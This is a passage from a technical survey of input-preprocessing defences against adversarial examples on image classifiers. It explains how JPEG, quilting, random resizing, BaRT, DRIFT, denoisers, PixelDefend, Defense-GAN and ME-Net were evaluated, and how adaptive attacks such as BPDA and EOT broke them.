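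Kaul and colleagues, who want detectors with mathematical guarantees, describe MagNet and similar methods as heuristics that adaptive attackers routinely bypass. New defences of this type still appear without adaptive tests. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) puts a single-layer autoencoder in front of a network that locates objects in images, and reports that this recovers some of the performance lost to an attack using Perlin noise, a smooth computer-generated texture. The paper leaves tests against the FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks for later work and acknowledges that it did not test an attacker who knows about the autoencoder.

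## JPEG, quilting and random resizing: how attackers handle missing gradients

An attacker can compute a gradient through every part of MagNet, which makes it easy to break. Guo and colleagues (ICLR 2018) argued that a strong filter should have no usable gradient and should behave randomly. They tested five transformations on ImageNet photographs: random cropping and rescaling, rounding to 3 bits, JPEG compression, total variance minimisation and image quilting. They had the most confidence in the last two.

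### JPEG compression

JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels and treats each block as a sum of 64 fixed patterns, which range from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. The discrete cosine transform calculates how much of each pattern a block contains. The quantisation stage then divides each amount by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The finer patterns have larger steps because people hardly notice errors in them. To display the picture, a program multiplies the whole numbers by the step sizes and adds the patterns together in the resulting amounts.

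At quality 75 out of 100, the setting Guo and colleagues used, a common JPEG table has a step size of 8 for the flat component, which represents a block's average brightness, and 50 for the finest pattern. If an attacker alternately raises and lowers the pixels of a plain grey block by 3 on the 0–255 scale, the largest component of the resulting checkerboard is about 20. This is less than half its step of 50, so it rounds to zero. The smaller components also round to zero, and the block comes out plain grey again. Brightening the whole block by 3 survives because it changes the flat component by 24, exactly three steps of 8.

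A textured block is less predictable, because its components don't start at zero and even a small change can move one across a rounding boundary. JPEG therefore erases some small changes and enlarges others, as rounding the pixels does.

### Total variance minimisation and quilting

Total variance minimisation drops about half of the pixel values at random and looks for a smooth image that fits the rest. If M is 1 for the values it keeps and 0 for the others, the new image z minimises

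‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

where ⊙ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry. The first term keeps z close to the remaining pixels. TV(z), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and between neighbouring columns. Guo and colleagues set λ to 0.03. A faint perturbation in a clear sky adds variation that the remaining pixels hardly justify, so it nearly vanishes. The method also smooths away some real texture.

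Quilting replaces every pixel of the input image with pixels from stored patches. Guo and colleagues collected a million 5×5-pixel patches from ordinary ImageNet photographs. For each position on a grid, the algorithm finds the stored patches closest to the input patch, picks one, and cuts the overlaps between neighbouring patches where the seams show least. The attacker's pixels don't appear in the finished image, but they still determine which patches the algorithm picks, so the attacker keeps some indirect control over the result.

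### The accuracy first reported

The classifier was ResNet-50, a standard network that classified 76% of clean images correctly. All the attackers were static. On adversarial images, the unmodified classifier was right 40% to 60% of the time with cropping, and 30% to 40% of the time with total variance minimisation or quilting.

Guo and colleagues then retrained the classifier on transformed images but kept the adversarial examples made for the original classifier. With the retrained classifier, quilting resisted 80% to 90% of the attacks. Quilting always used the closest patch in that test, so randomness cannot explain the result. In later tests, Guo and colleagues had it choose randomly among the ten closest patches.

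In a harder test, the attacks targeted the retrained classifiers, but still without the transformation. The table gives accuracy in per cent for perturbations whose L2 norm averaged 6% of the image's L2 norm.

| Attack | Cropping | Total variance | Quilting | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 | 80.3 |
| FGSM | 49.5 | 31.4 | 39.6 | 69.2 |
| Iterative FGSM | 43.9 | 41.0 | 33.2 | 5.1 |
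| DeepFool | 44.9 | 44.7 | 34.5 | 1.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 41.1 | 48.4 | 30.5 | 22.2 |

The last column is for a classifier trained on FGSM examples made with several networks, which explains its good result against FGSM. The comparison favours the transformations because the attacker had complete knowledge of the adversarially trained classifier, but in the other three columns didn't know that the input was transformed before classification. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this difference.

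Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, relied on randomness alone. Their defence enlarges a 299×299 image to a random size of up to 330×330, then places it at a random position in a 331×331 frame of black pixels. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. On clean images that the classifiers had already got right, accuracy stayed above 97%. Combined with adversarial training, the defence came second among 107 entries in a defence competition at the NIPS conference.

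Static attacks that look for the smallest change did very badly against random resizing and padding. Carlini-Wagner's L2 attack reduced Inception-v3's accuracy from 100% to 0%, and the defence restored it to 96.9%. Even enlarging the image by a single pixel in each dimension, from 330×330 to 331×331, restored accuracy to 97.8%. The adversarial examples were fitted so closely to one arrangement of pixels that almost any disturbance made them fail.

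Xie and colleagues also tested an attacker who searched for a single perturbation that worked on 21 chosen patterns. Accuracy fell to 62.9% under Carlini-Wagner and to 32.8%, the lowest result, under FGSM with a budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale. They considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns computationally impossible.

### Why a missing gradient does not protect the model

As the attacks on feature squeezing showed, rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, as does quilting. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the closest stored patch, and therefore the output, unchanged. When a different patch becomes the closest, the output jumps.

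Rounding pixel values has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so multiplying the classifier's gradient by it gives an attack no indication of how to change the image. But the rounded values still jump at certain thresholds, and an image that crosses several of them may well be misclassified. Rounding therefore blocks one way of searching for adversarial examples without removing them, which is why He and colleagues could get past it without using its gradient.

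Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. They distinguish three causes. Operations such as rounding make the gradient wrong or non-existent, random operations make it change between runs, and very long chains of computation make it vanish or explode. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 with claims of white-box robustness but no mathematical guarantee. They found obfuscated gradients in seven, and broke six of those completely and one partially.

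### BPDA: borrowing a slope

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with missing gradients. For a filter g and a classifier h, the chain rule of calculus gives the gradient of the loss as

∇ₓL(h(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(h(z), y),  at z = g(x)

The first factor, J_g(x), measures how much each pixel of the filter's output changes with each pixel of its input, and it is all zeros for rounding. The second factor is the classifier's ordinary gradient at the filtered image z.

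BPDA runs the real filter forwards to obtain z, and on the way back replaces J_g with the derivative of a smooth function that resembles g. A filter of this kind must return an image much like its input, or the classifier would fail on clean images. The simplest stand-in is therefore the identity function, s(x) = x, whose derivative is 1 for each pixel with respect to itself. The gradient then becomes

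∇ₓL(h(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(h(z), y),  at z = g(x)

In practice, the attacker filters the image, computes the classifier's gradient there, and applies it to the unfiltered image.

A filter that rounds to 4 bits, or multiples of 1/15, changes a pixel value of 0.42 (6.3/15) to 0.40 (6/15). Suppose the classifier's loss rises with the rounded value at a slope of 2. The rounding function has a slope of 0 at 0.42, so the true gradient is 2 × 0 = 0 and projected gradient descent leaves the pixel unchanged. If the attacker uses the identity function's slope of 1 instead, the gradient is 2 × 1 = 2, and the attacker raises the pixel value to increase the loss.

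A step of 0.02 moves the pixel from 0.42 to 0.44, or 6.6 fifteenths, which is past the rounding boundary at 6.5. The rounded value rises from 0.40 to 7/15, about 0.467, and the loss rises by roughly 2 × 0.067 = 0.13. A step of 0.01 would move the pixel only to 0.43, which still rounds to 0.40, but the gradient would stay the same and the next step would cross the boundary.

BPDA's stand-in for the filter is inaccurate at every step, because the real output moves either too much or not at all. These errors tend to even out over many pixels and iterations, so BPDA usually needs more iterations than an ordinary attack. The attack must keep the real filter in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes, their attacks became many times weaker or failed, because they were attacking a different defence.

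### EOT: averaging over the randomness

A random defence draws a new transformation t for each input, so an example that works for one draw may fail for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) raises the average loss over all draws. Because the distribution of t does not depend on x, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, and the attacker can estimate it from k random draws:

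∇ₓ E[L(h(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓL(h(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/k) · Σⱼ ∇ₓL(h(tⱼ(x)), y)

Suppose that for one pixel, four equally likely resizings give loss gradients of +3, −2, +1 and +2. An attacker who uses a single random resizing moves the pixel in the wrong direction one time in four. The average gradient is +1, so increasing the pixel's value slightly raises the average loss. To estimate this average, the attacker needs to know only the distribution of the transformations, not which one the defender will draw.

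For a filter that is both random and non-differentiable, such as quilting, the attacker uses BPDA inside each draw and averages the results.

### Accuracy before and after

Athalye and colleagues used EOT against cropping. They used BPDA against rounding and JPEG, replacing each transformation with the identity function on the backward pass. They combined both methods against total variance minimisation and quilting. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with randomly chosen target classes, and counted an attack on random resizing as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten random draws.

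| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy after the new attack | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest of Guo and colleagues' transformations | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% | BPDA and EOT |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | EOT |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% | BPDA |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. BPDA reduced accuracy to 9% for PixelDefend, which rebuilds images with a generative model. It only partly succeeded against Defense-GAN, a similar defence.

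The budget for the first row was very small, an L2 perturbation of 1% of the image's norm. For a typical photograph, that means an average change of about 0.005 per pixel value, or just over 1 on the 0–255 scale. Athalye and colleagues give 0.005 in their results table but 0.05 in the text, and only the first fits the 1% figure. Guo and colleagues' defences failed even at the 1% budget, the smallest they had considered. The budget for the other two rows was the usual 8 on the 0–255 scale.

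Their paper adds that quilting may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how the defender does it. *Shield* (2018), which proposes a JPEG-based defence, recommends using it only alongside other techniques.

### Signs of gradient masking

A stronger attack should never do worse than a weaker one. Athalye and colleagues list five results that break this rule and so suggest that gradient masking has disrupted the attack:

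- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradients succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

Some of these signs were visible in the original papers. In Xie and colleagues' test with 21 patterns, accuracy was 32.8% under FGSM but 81.3% under DeepFool, an iterative attack. The comparison isn't exact, because FGSM used the largest perturbation allowed and DeepFool looked for the smallest one that worked. The evidence was clearer for thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training. Accuracy was 80% under its designers' own white-box attack, but only 67% on examples transferred from another network.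 BPDA later reduced accuracy to 30%, which was worse than adversarial training alone.

A defence can pass all five checks and still mask its gradients. For random defences, Carlini and colleagues also recommend fixing the random choices, confirming that the attack works, and then gradually restoring the randomness. If the attack fails even with all the random choices fixed, the problem is in the attack, and the failure is not evidence about whether randomness helps.

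### A barrage of transformations

Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, responded by combining many weak transformations. Their defence, BaRT, randomises which transformations it applies, their order and their strength. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming, colour changes and denoising among the transformations. Raff and colleagues hoped that no single perturbation could remain effective against so many combinations.

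According to NVIDIA, BaRT uses up to 25 transformations and reached 57.1% accuracy under attack, 24 times the earlier figure. This is top-5 accuracy, which is more lenient than the other accuracies here because it counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the five most probable. Raff and colleagues tested BaRT against BPDA and EOT together, which made the result more credible than Guo's or Xie's.

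The weak point of Raff and colleagues' attack was its substitute for the missing gradients, the derivative of a small neural network trained to imitate each transformation. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt BaRT, because its designers could not release their code, and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The attacks had a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale and differed only in how they computed the gradient.

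| Gradient used by the attack | Accuracy of full BaRT | Accuracy with differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Trained imitations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where it exists, imitations elsewhere | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The networks trained to imitate the transformations worked less well than the identity function, which ignores the transformation. Each output pixel could depend only on input pixels within 11 pixels of it, so the networks could not reproduce a crop, which moves pixels much further. Errors also build up when a defence applies several transformations in sequence. A failed BPDA attack therefore doesn't prove that a defence works, because the attack may have used a poor approximation of the transformation.

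Most of BaRT's transformations have exact gradients, and an attacker who uses them has only the randomness to overcome. To test how much protection the randomness gives, Sitawarin and colleagues built the best defence they could from 33 differentiable transformations, using an automatic search to tune how often and how strongly to apply them. Its accuracy on Imagenette was 70.8% under an ordinary EOT attack and 6.3% under their own attack.

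The stronger attack made three changes to get more out of noisy gradients. First, it averaged the logits over the random draws before computing the loss, which was the gap between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. Second, it gave more weight to the gradients that pass through a network's shortcut connections, which transfer better. Third, it used an optimiser with momentum, which smooths out the noise by carrying over part of each previous step. The optimiser alone reduced accuracy to 23%, while the other two changes without momentum reduced it to 51%. The attack needed more than a thousand iterations before accuracy levelled off.

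AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, did worst, leaving 85.5% accuracy even when combined with EOT. It was designed for models that always give the same answer to the same input, and it usually stops as soon as the model makes one mistake. Against a randomised defence, that mistake may be due to chance. High accuracy against AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that a randomised defence works.

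Random transformations added some robustness on CIFAR-10, where the best attack left 29.9% accuracy at a budget of 8. Adversarial training kept 45.3% on its own and 41.3% when combined with the random transformations, so adding randomness did not improve it.

### Training away the protection

Random resizing took even less effort to break. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues repeated earlier attacks but dropped EOT, using one random draw per step. The original attack on Guo and colleagues' defence used 1,000 steps with 30 draws each, or 30,000 gradients. With one draw per step and smaller steps, the attack succeeded on 99.0% of images using 1,000 gradients. Against random resizing and padding, which has 12,528 possible patterns, an attack using 200 gradients succeeded on 100%.

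An iterative attack samples a new random transformation at every step, so it averages over the randomness even without expectation over transformation (EOT). The number of possible transformations matters little if their gradients mostly point in similar directions. EOT still helps when a defence is random enough, and Gao and colleagues do not conclude that evaluators can drop it.

Strong random transformations lower clean accuracy, so the defender trains the classifier on transformed images to restore it. But this training removes the protection, because a classifier that gives the same answer with and without the transformation is fooled by the same adversarial examples in both cases.

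Gao and colleagues work this out for a toy problem with one number as input. The two classes are normally distributed with means −1 and +1 and standard deviation 1, and the classifier looks only at the input's sign. The attacker can move the input by ε towards the wrong side. The defence adds a random number with mean 1, which shifts the input to the right by 1 on average. The defender can then retrain the classifier, which moves its threshold from 0 to 1, and take a majority vote over many random draws.

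They measure robustness as the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack. Without a defence, this share is Φ(1 − ε)/Φ(1), where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. For ε = 0.5 and random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, their formulas give the first two columns below, and the third column is the product of the first two.

| Stage | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack |
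|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Classifier retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The defence initially raises the values in the middle column, but retraining and voting bring them back to where they started. Gao and colleagues prove that, in this setting, robustness always falls as the classifier becomes less sensitive to the randomness. Robustness also fell in their experiments on real images when they retrained the classifier.

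The last column shows that the random shift makes the system wrong more often under attack as well as on clean inputs. The system looks more robust in the middle column only because that measure leaves out inputs it misclassifies because of the shift. The toy problem has one dimension, and the worst direction is the same for every random draw, so it cannot show whether randomness might hide the right direction in a real image. It does show that robustness measured only on correctly classified images can improve while the defence causes more errors.

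In the blog post *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), the same researchers accept that randomness makes attacks harder for someone who can send the model only a limited number of queries. But they found no evidence that random preprocessing works against white-box attackers, except when it is used to prove guarantees.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) points out that randomness can also favour an attacker who can retry. If an image fools the classifier in only 20% of random draws, submitting it ten times gives an 89% chance of at least one success. Without randomness, resubmitting a failed image gains nothing. The paper recommends that anyone proposing a random defence also test it with the randomness removed.

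### DRIFT: filters trained to disagree

Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, agree that random transformations fail because their gradients point in similar directions. They trained four small filters to have gradients that differ as much as possible and placed them in front of an unchanged ImageNet classifier. The defence picks one filter at random for each input. The training penalises the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients of each pair of filters, which is 0 when the gradients are at right angles and 1 when they are parallel. The training also includes adversarial examples made for the classifier alone. The filters are differentiable, so an attacker has no missing gradient to replace.

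The experiments compared DRIFT with JPEG at quality 50 and with a version of BaRT that applies five transformations. The perturbation budget was 4 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The ranges cover four classifiers.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Static PGD | Adaptive PGD | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 45–81% | 19–41% | 0% | 0% |
| BaRT | 51–74% | 23–31% | 5–11% | 0–9% |
| DRIFT | 80–85% | 75–77% | 48–57% | 48–55% |

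JPEG and BaRT did as badly as the earlier work suggested. DRIFT's results are far better, but the adaptive attack on it was weak. The figures in the table come from EOT with exact gradients. In their text, Guesmi and Shafique highlight higher figures, such as 60.2% on a ResNet, from an attack that also used BPDA. BPDA only weakens the attack here, because it replaces the filters' exact gradients with the identity.

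The attack ran for 40 steps with five random draws each, or 200 gradients per image, compared with 30,000 in the original attack on random resizing. *Stochastic Security* (2020) gives 10 to 30 draws as typical. Guesmi and Shafique did test more draws on one classifier, a vision transformer, and its accuracy fell steadily:

| Budget (0–255 scale) | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
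| 1 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 2 | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

At the main test's budget of 4, increasing the number of draws from 5 to 20 removed a third of the reported robustness, and accuracy was still falling at 20. Guesmi and Shafique checked that the gradients were accurate and the loss surface smooth, which is evidence against the kind of masking that rounding causes. Those checks don't show that 40 steps were enough. Sitawarin and colleagues' earlier attack on random transformations needed over a thousand steps, even with a better loss and optimiser.

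The theoretical argument for DRIFT only bounds how well a perturbation made for one filter transfers to the others, which Meng and Chen had also hoped would be limited for MagNet's eight autoencoders. It also doesn't rule out an attack on all the filters together. If four filters' gradients are equally long and at right angles to each other, a step along their sum raises the loss for every filter at once. To a first approximation, each loss rises half as fast as it would with a step of the same L2 length aimed at that filter alone, so the attack is weaker but still feasible.

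With only four filters, the attacker can compute all four gradients at each step instead of sampling. This gives the exact average for less work than five random draws, which include only about three of the four filters on average. Guesmi and Shafique do not report that attack. Until someone runs it for enough steps, the 38.6% is best read as an upper limit on DRIFT's robustness for that classifier and budget.

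## Trained denoisers and generative models as filters

JPEG was designed to store photographs, not to remove adversarial perturbations. Between 2017 and 2019, several groups tried to improve on it with filters that were either trained on adversarial examples or based on a statistical model of ordinary images.

### Why small errors grow

The obvious way to train a denoiser is to feed it adversarial copies of many images and minimise the pixel error ‖x − x̂‖₁, where x is the original image and x̂ is the denoiser's output.

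In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) built such a denoiser for ImageNet photographs. It estimates the perturbation and subtracts it from the image. Against static attacks with a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale, it cut the average pixel error by more than 60%, but the classifier's accuracy fell slightly, from 14.4% to 13.8%.

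The arithmetic behind adversarial examples helps explain this. In the earlier example of a colour photograph, tiny shifts together raised a weighted sum by more than 10. A denoiser that removes 60% of every shift still leaves a rise of about 4, because what remains of each shift still raises the sum. Random noise as small as these remaining shifts would typically change the sum by only about 0.01.

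Later layers make the problem worse. Liao and colleagues measured the relative error at each layer l as

E_l = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁ / ‖f_l(x)‖₁

where f_l is the layer's output. On 30 adversarial images, the error left by the denoiser grew from layer to layer. At the top of the network it was close to the error for images that had not been denoised at all, and much higher than the error caused by random noise.

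### Training on the classifier's own features

The remedy was to stop comparing pixels. The high-level representation guided denoiser passes both the original and the denoised image through the classifier, whose weights stay fixed, and minimises

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

where l is now a layer near the end of the network. One version uses the last convolutional layer and another the logits. A leftover error that the classifier ignores costs the denoiser nothing, while one that shifts the logits costs a lot, however faint it looks. Training requires pairs of clean and adversarial images but no labels.

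The table gives accuracy in per cent. Liao and colleagues made some of the adversarial examples with the protected classifier, Inception-v3, alone or in a group of networks. They made the others with Inception-v4, which they did not use to train the denoiser.

| Defence | Clean | Inception-v3, budget 4 | Inception-v3, budget 16 | Inception-v4, budget 4 | Inception-v4, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
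| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 61.2 | 41.0 |
| Ordinary denoiser | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 67.5 | 55.7 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9 | 69.8 | 58.0 | 72.4 | 62.0 |
| Denoiser guided by logits | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 72.2 |

The guided denoiser lowered clean accuracy by half a percentage point and needed only 30,000 photographs, from which Liao and colleagues made 210,000 adversarial training images. It also worked with a ResNet it had not been trained with, raising accuracy at a perturbation budget of 16 from 38.4% to 71.7%, nearly as high as the 72.9% from a denoiser trained with that ResNet.

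The guided denoiser's output was further from the original image, pixel by pixel, than the adversarial image was. The denoiser overcorrected the attacker's changes and added some of its own that pushed the classifier towards the right answer. Liao and colleagues therefore describe it as an anti-adversarial transformer as much as a denoiser.

A version of Liao and colleagues' denoiser with four classifiers, each with a denoiser trained on that classifier's own features, won the NIPS 2017 defence competition. It scored 0.953 against 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attacks, ahead of the runner-up, which used random resizing and scored 0.924. But every defence faced the same attacks, so the competition did not test what an attacker with access to the winning denoiser could do. Liao and colleagues' own "white-box" tests did not test this either. They acknowledge in a footnote that the attackers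 were unaware of the defence, so these attacks were static.

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran the missing test by applying projected gradient descent to the denoiser and classifier together. They could do this directly because the denoiser is an ordinary neural network with usable gradients and no randomness. With a perturbation budget of 4, accuracy fell to 0% and every targeted attack succeeded. They also used BPDA to break Pixel Deflection, which replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the image. Targeted attacks on it succeeded 97% of the time.

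*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) keeps the original wording despite the re-test, crediting the guided denoiser with greater robustness to white-box attacks. That claim holds only in Liao and colleagues' unusual sense of "white-box".

### APE-GAN: a filter that amplifies the attack

APE-GAN also learned from adversarial examples, but it was trained as a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator produces images while a discriminator tries to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. The generator usually starts from random numbers, but APE-GAN's starts from an adversarial image and has to produce one that looks clean. APE-GAN was trained on FGSM examples and was claimed to resist many other attacks.

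Carlini and Wagner applied their L2 attack to the generator and classifier together, and it succeeded on every image. The average perturbation was 2.17 on MNIST, up from 2.04 for the undefended classifier, and 0.72 on CIFAR-10, up from 0.43.

Carlini and Wagner then measured the average distance from the original images, which was 4.3 for the adversarial inputs and 5.8 after APE-GAN had filtered them. The filter therefore increased the distortion it was meant to remove, and it darkened faint lines that the attack had drawn. Carlini and Wagner do not state the dataset or unit for these two figures, which are larger than the distances in their results table, so only the comparison between them is informative.

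The guided denoiser also moved images away from the originals and did well against static attacks, so a larger pixel error does not by itself mean that a filter has failed. But an attacker who can compute gradients through a filter can control how it changes the image and use those changes as part of the attack. The changes do not count towards the perturbation budget.

### PixelDefend: moving towards more probable images

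The guided denoiser and APE-GAN both needed adversarial examples for training, and might have failed against unfamiliar attacks even without an adaptive attacker. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used only clean images. They trained a PixelCNN, a network that assigns a probability to any image by predicting each pixel value from those before it, row by row:

p(X) = Π p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

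Adversarial images usually received much lower probabilities than clean ones, even when people could hardly see the difference. Song and colleagues concluded that classifiers fail on them mainly because training had provided few examples from that region. Their filter therefore looks for the most probable image X* near the input X:

maximise p(X*) subject to ‖X* − X‖∞ ≤ ε_defend

Solving this exactly would take far too long, and a standard gradient-based optimiser often made the image less probable. PixelDefend instead works through the image one value at a time, picking the most probable value in the permitted range given the values already chosen. If a value is 120 and ε_defend is 16, the range is 104 to 136. If the PixelCNN gives 111 the highest probability in that range, PixelDefend replaces 120 with 111.

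If ε_defend is too small, the defence may be unable to recover the clean image, and if it is too large, every image moves towards the same highly probable one. With ε_defend at 16, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92% to between 85% and 88%. The table gives a ResNet's accuracy, in per cent, under the most successful attack tried.

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Budget 2 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
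| None | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature squeezing | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with the basic iterative method | 74 | 32 | 6 |
| PixelDefend | 71 | 46 | 24 |
| PixelDefend and adversarial training with FGSM | 81 | 69 | 56 |

These attackers knew the classifier's weights but ignored PixelDefend, so the comparison with adversarial training is uneven.

Song and colleagues tried to attack PixelDefend and the classifier together. PixelDefend runs the PixelCNN for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, which makes the defence an extremely deep network. The gradient vanished during backpropagation, and the attack returned the original images unchanged. The attack took about ten hours to process 100 images. Song and colleagues also argued that because the PixelCNN and the classifier were trained separately, the changes that make an image more probable under the PixelCNN should have little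 to do with those that fool the classifier. They nevertheless published their code and invited others to attack the defence.

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid backpropagating through the long chain of computation. PixelDefend can change a value by at most 16 out of 255, so its output always resembles its input, and the attack can treat it as the identity function when computing gradients. The attack reduced accuracy at a budget of 8 from 46% to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust than adversarial training alone.

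In Song and colleagues' measurements, random noise also made images much less probable but barely affected the classifier, which may help explain why probability was a poor guide. A low probability shows that someone has disturbed the image, but not whether the disturbance is harmful. Raising the probability also doesn't guarantee a return to the original, because the most probable image in the permitted range may be a different one that still contains the attacker's influence.

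### Defense-GAN: the closest image a generator can produce

PixelDefend may return any image near the input. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, imposed a much stricter condition, that the classifier should only ever see images made by a GAN. They trained the GAN on clean images and kept its generator G, which turns a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, into an image. To classify an input x, Defense-GAN searches for

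z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖₂²

and gives G(z*) to the classifier. If the generator can draw only convincing digits, it should have no way to reproduce the attacker's pattern. MagNet's autoencoder computes its reconstruction in one pass, whereas Defense-GAN runs 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points and keeps the best match.

In Samangouei and colleagues' white-box tests on MNIST, four classifiers protected by Defense-GAN kept 92% to 99% accuracy. Under the same attacks, their accuracy was 2% to 33% with no defence and 2% to 19% with MagNet.

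Under white-box FGSM, increasing the number of search steps from 25 to 200 raised one classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 98.8%. But when the examples came from a substitute network, accuracy began to fall after a certain number of steps, because a longer search reproduced some of the perturbation too. Longer searches also made it harder to differentiate through the defence, which suggests that gradient masking accounted for part of the white-box result.

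Athalye and colleagues first asked what would happen if the search were perfect. They looked for adversarial examples among the generator's own images by minimising

‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is the loss from the Carlini-Wagner attack. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, and the classifier would get it wrong. They found one for every image, at an average L2 distance of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the undefended classifier. The attack avoids the vanishing gradient because it goes through the generator only once per step.

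These examples did not fool the real Defense-GAN. Its search is imperfect, so even when the generator can produce an input image exactly, the search returns a slightly different one, and this small shift was enough to undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the defence itself with BPDA, but accuracy fell only to 55%, with an L2 perturbation of about 4. Defense-GAN was the one defence in their study that they broke only partially, because its search was inaccurate.

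The full break came in a 2019 revision of a paper by Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), *The Robust Manifold Defense*. They kept the idea of searching among the generator's images but allowed for the shift. At each step, the attack adds 100 different small random disturbances to G(z) and averages the loss over them, as in EOT:

maximise over z: E[ ℓ′(G(z) + σ·τ/‖τ‖₂) ], with G(z) within the budget of x

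Here τ is random noise, σ sets its size, and ℓ′ is the score of the best wrong class minus that of the correct one. The attack produces an image whose neighbours also fool the classifier, so it matters less which of them Defense-GAN returns. With the maximum perturbation set to Athalye and colleagues' average perturbation, accuracy fell to 3%. With Samangouei and colleagues' original settings, whose shorter search varies more between runs, accuracy fell to 5% after the attacker tried several values of σ for each image. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) accordingly lists Defense-GAN as broken.

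### ME-Net: deleting pixels and filling them in

*ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) replaced the trained image model with the assumption that an image, treated as a table of numbers, has low rank, meaning that every row is approximately a mixture of a few basic rows. In a picture of vertical stripes, for example, all the rows are identical, so any missing pixel can be filled in from the rows above and below. Real images are less regular, but in most MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, fewer than five basic patterns capture 90% of the energy (the sum of the squared pixel values).

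ME-Net deletes pixels at random and then estimates the complete table M̂. One method solves

minimise ‖M̂‖∗ subject to M̂ᵢⱼ ≈ Xᵢⱼ for every pixel that was kept

where the nuclear norm ‖M̂‖∗ is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure the strength of each basic pattern. A small nuclear norm favours tables with few patterns. Deletion is meant to break up the perturbation, and the reconstruction to restore the broad shapes. ME-Net doesn't train the filter, but it does train the classifier on ten reconstructions of each training image.

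Yang and colleagues reported that ME-Net was 91% to 94% accurate on CIFAR-10 adversarial examples transferred from a separately trained network, with a perturbation budget of 8. They also attacked the whole system with BPDA. This evaluation was more serious than those of earlier filters, and it led Tramèr and colleagues to choose ME-Net as one of their thirteen case studies.

They noticed that the BPDA attack used a single random deletion at each step, which made its gradients noisy. Restarting the attack many times doesn't help, because each attempt still follows noisy gradients. When they averaged the gradient over 40 deletions per step, accuracy fell from 35% to 15%. For a version with adversarial training, it fell from 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that the same kind of network achieves with adversarial training alone. The combination probably did worse because it had trained against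 the weaker attack.

They looked for the source of the remaining 15% and found that one of ME-Net's reconstruction methods hardly reconstructed anything on CIFAR-10, where its output was nearly the same as the image with the pixels deleted. When they removed the filter and attacked the classifier alone, they could not get its accuracy below 10%. Most of the surviving robustness therefore seems to have come from training on damaged images.

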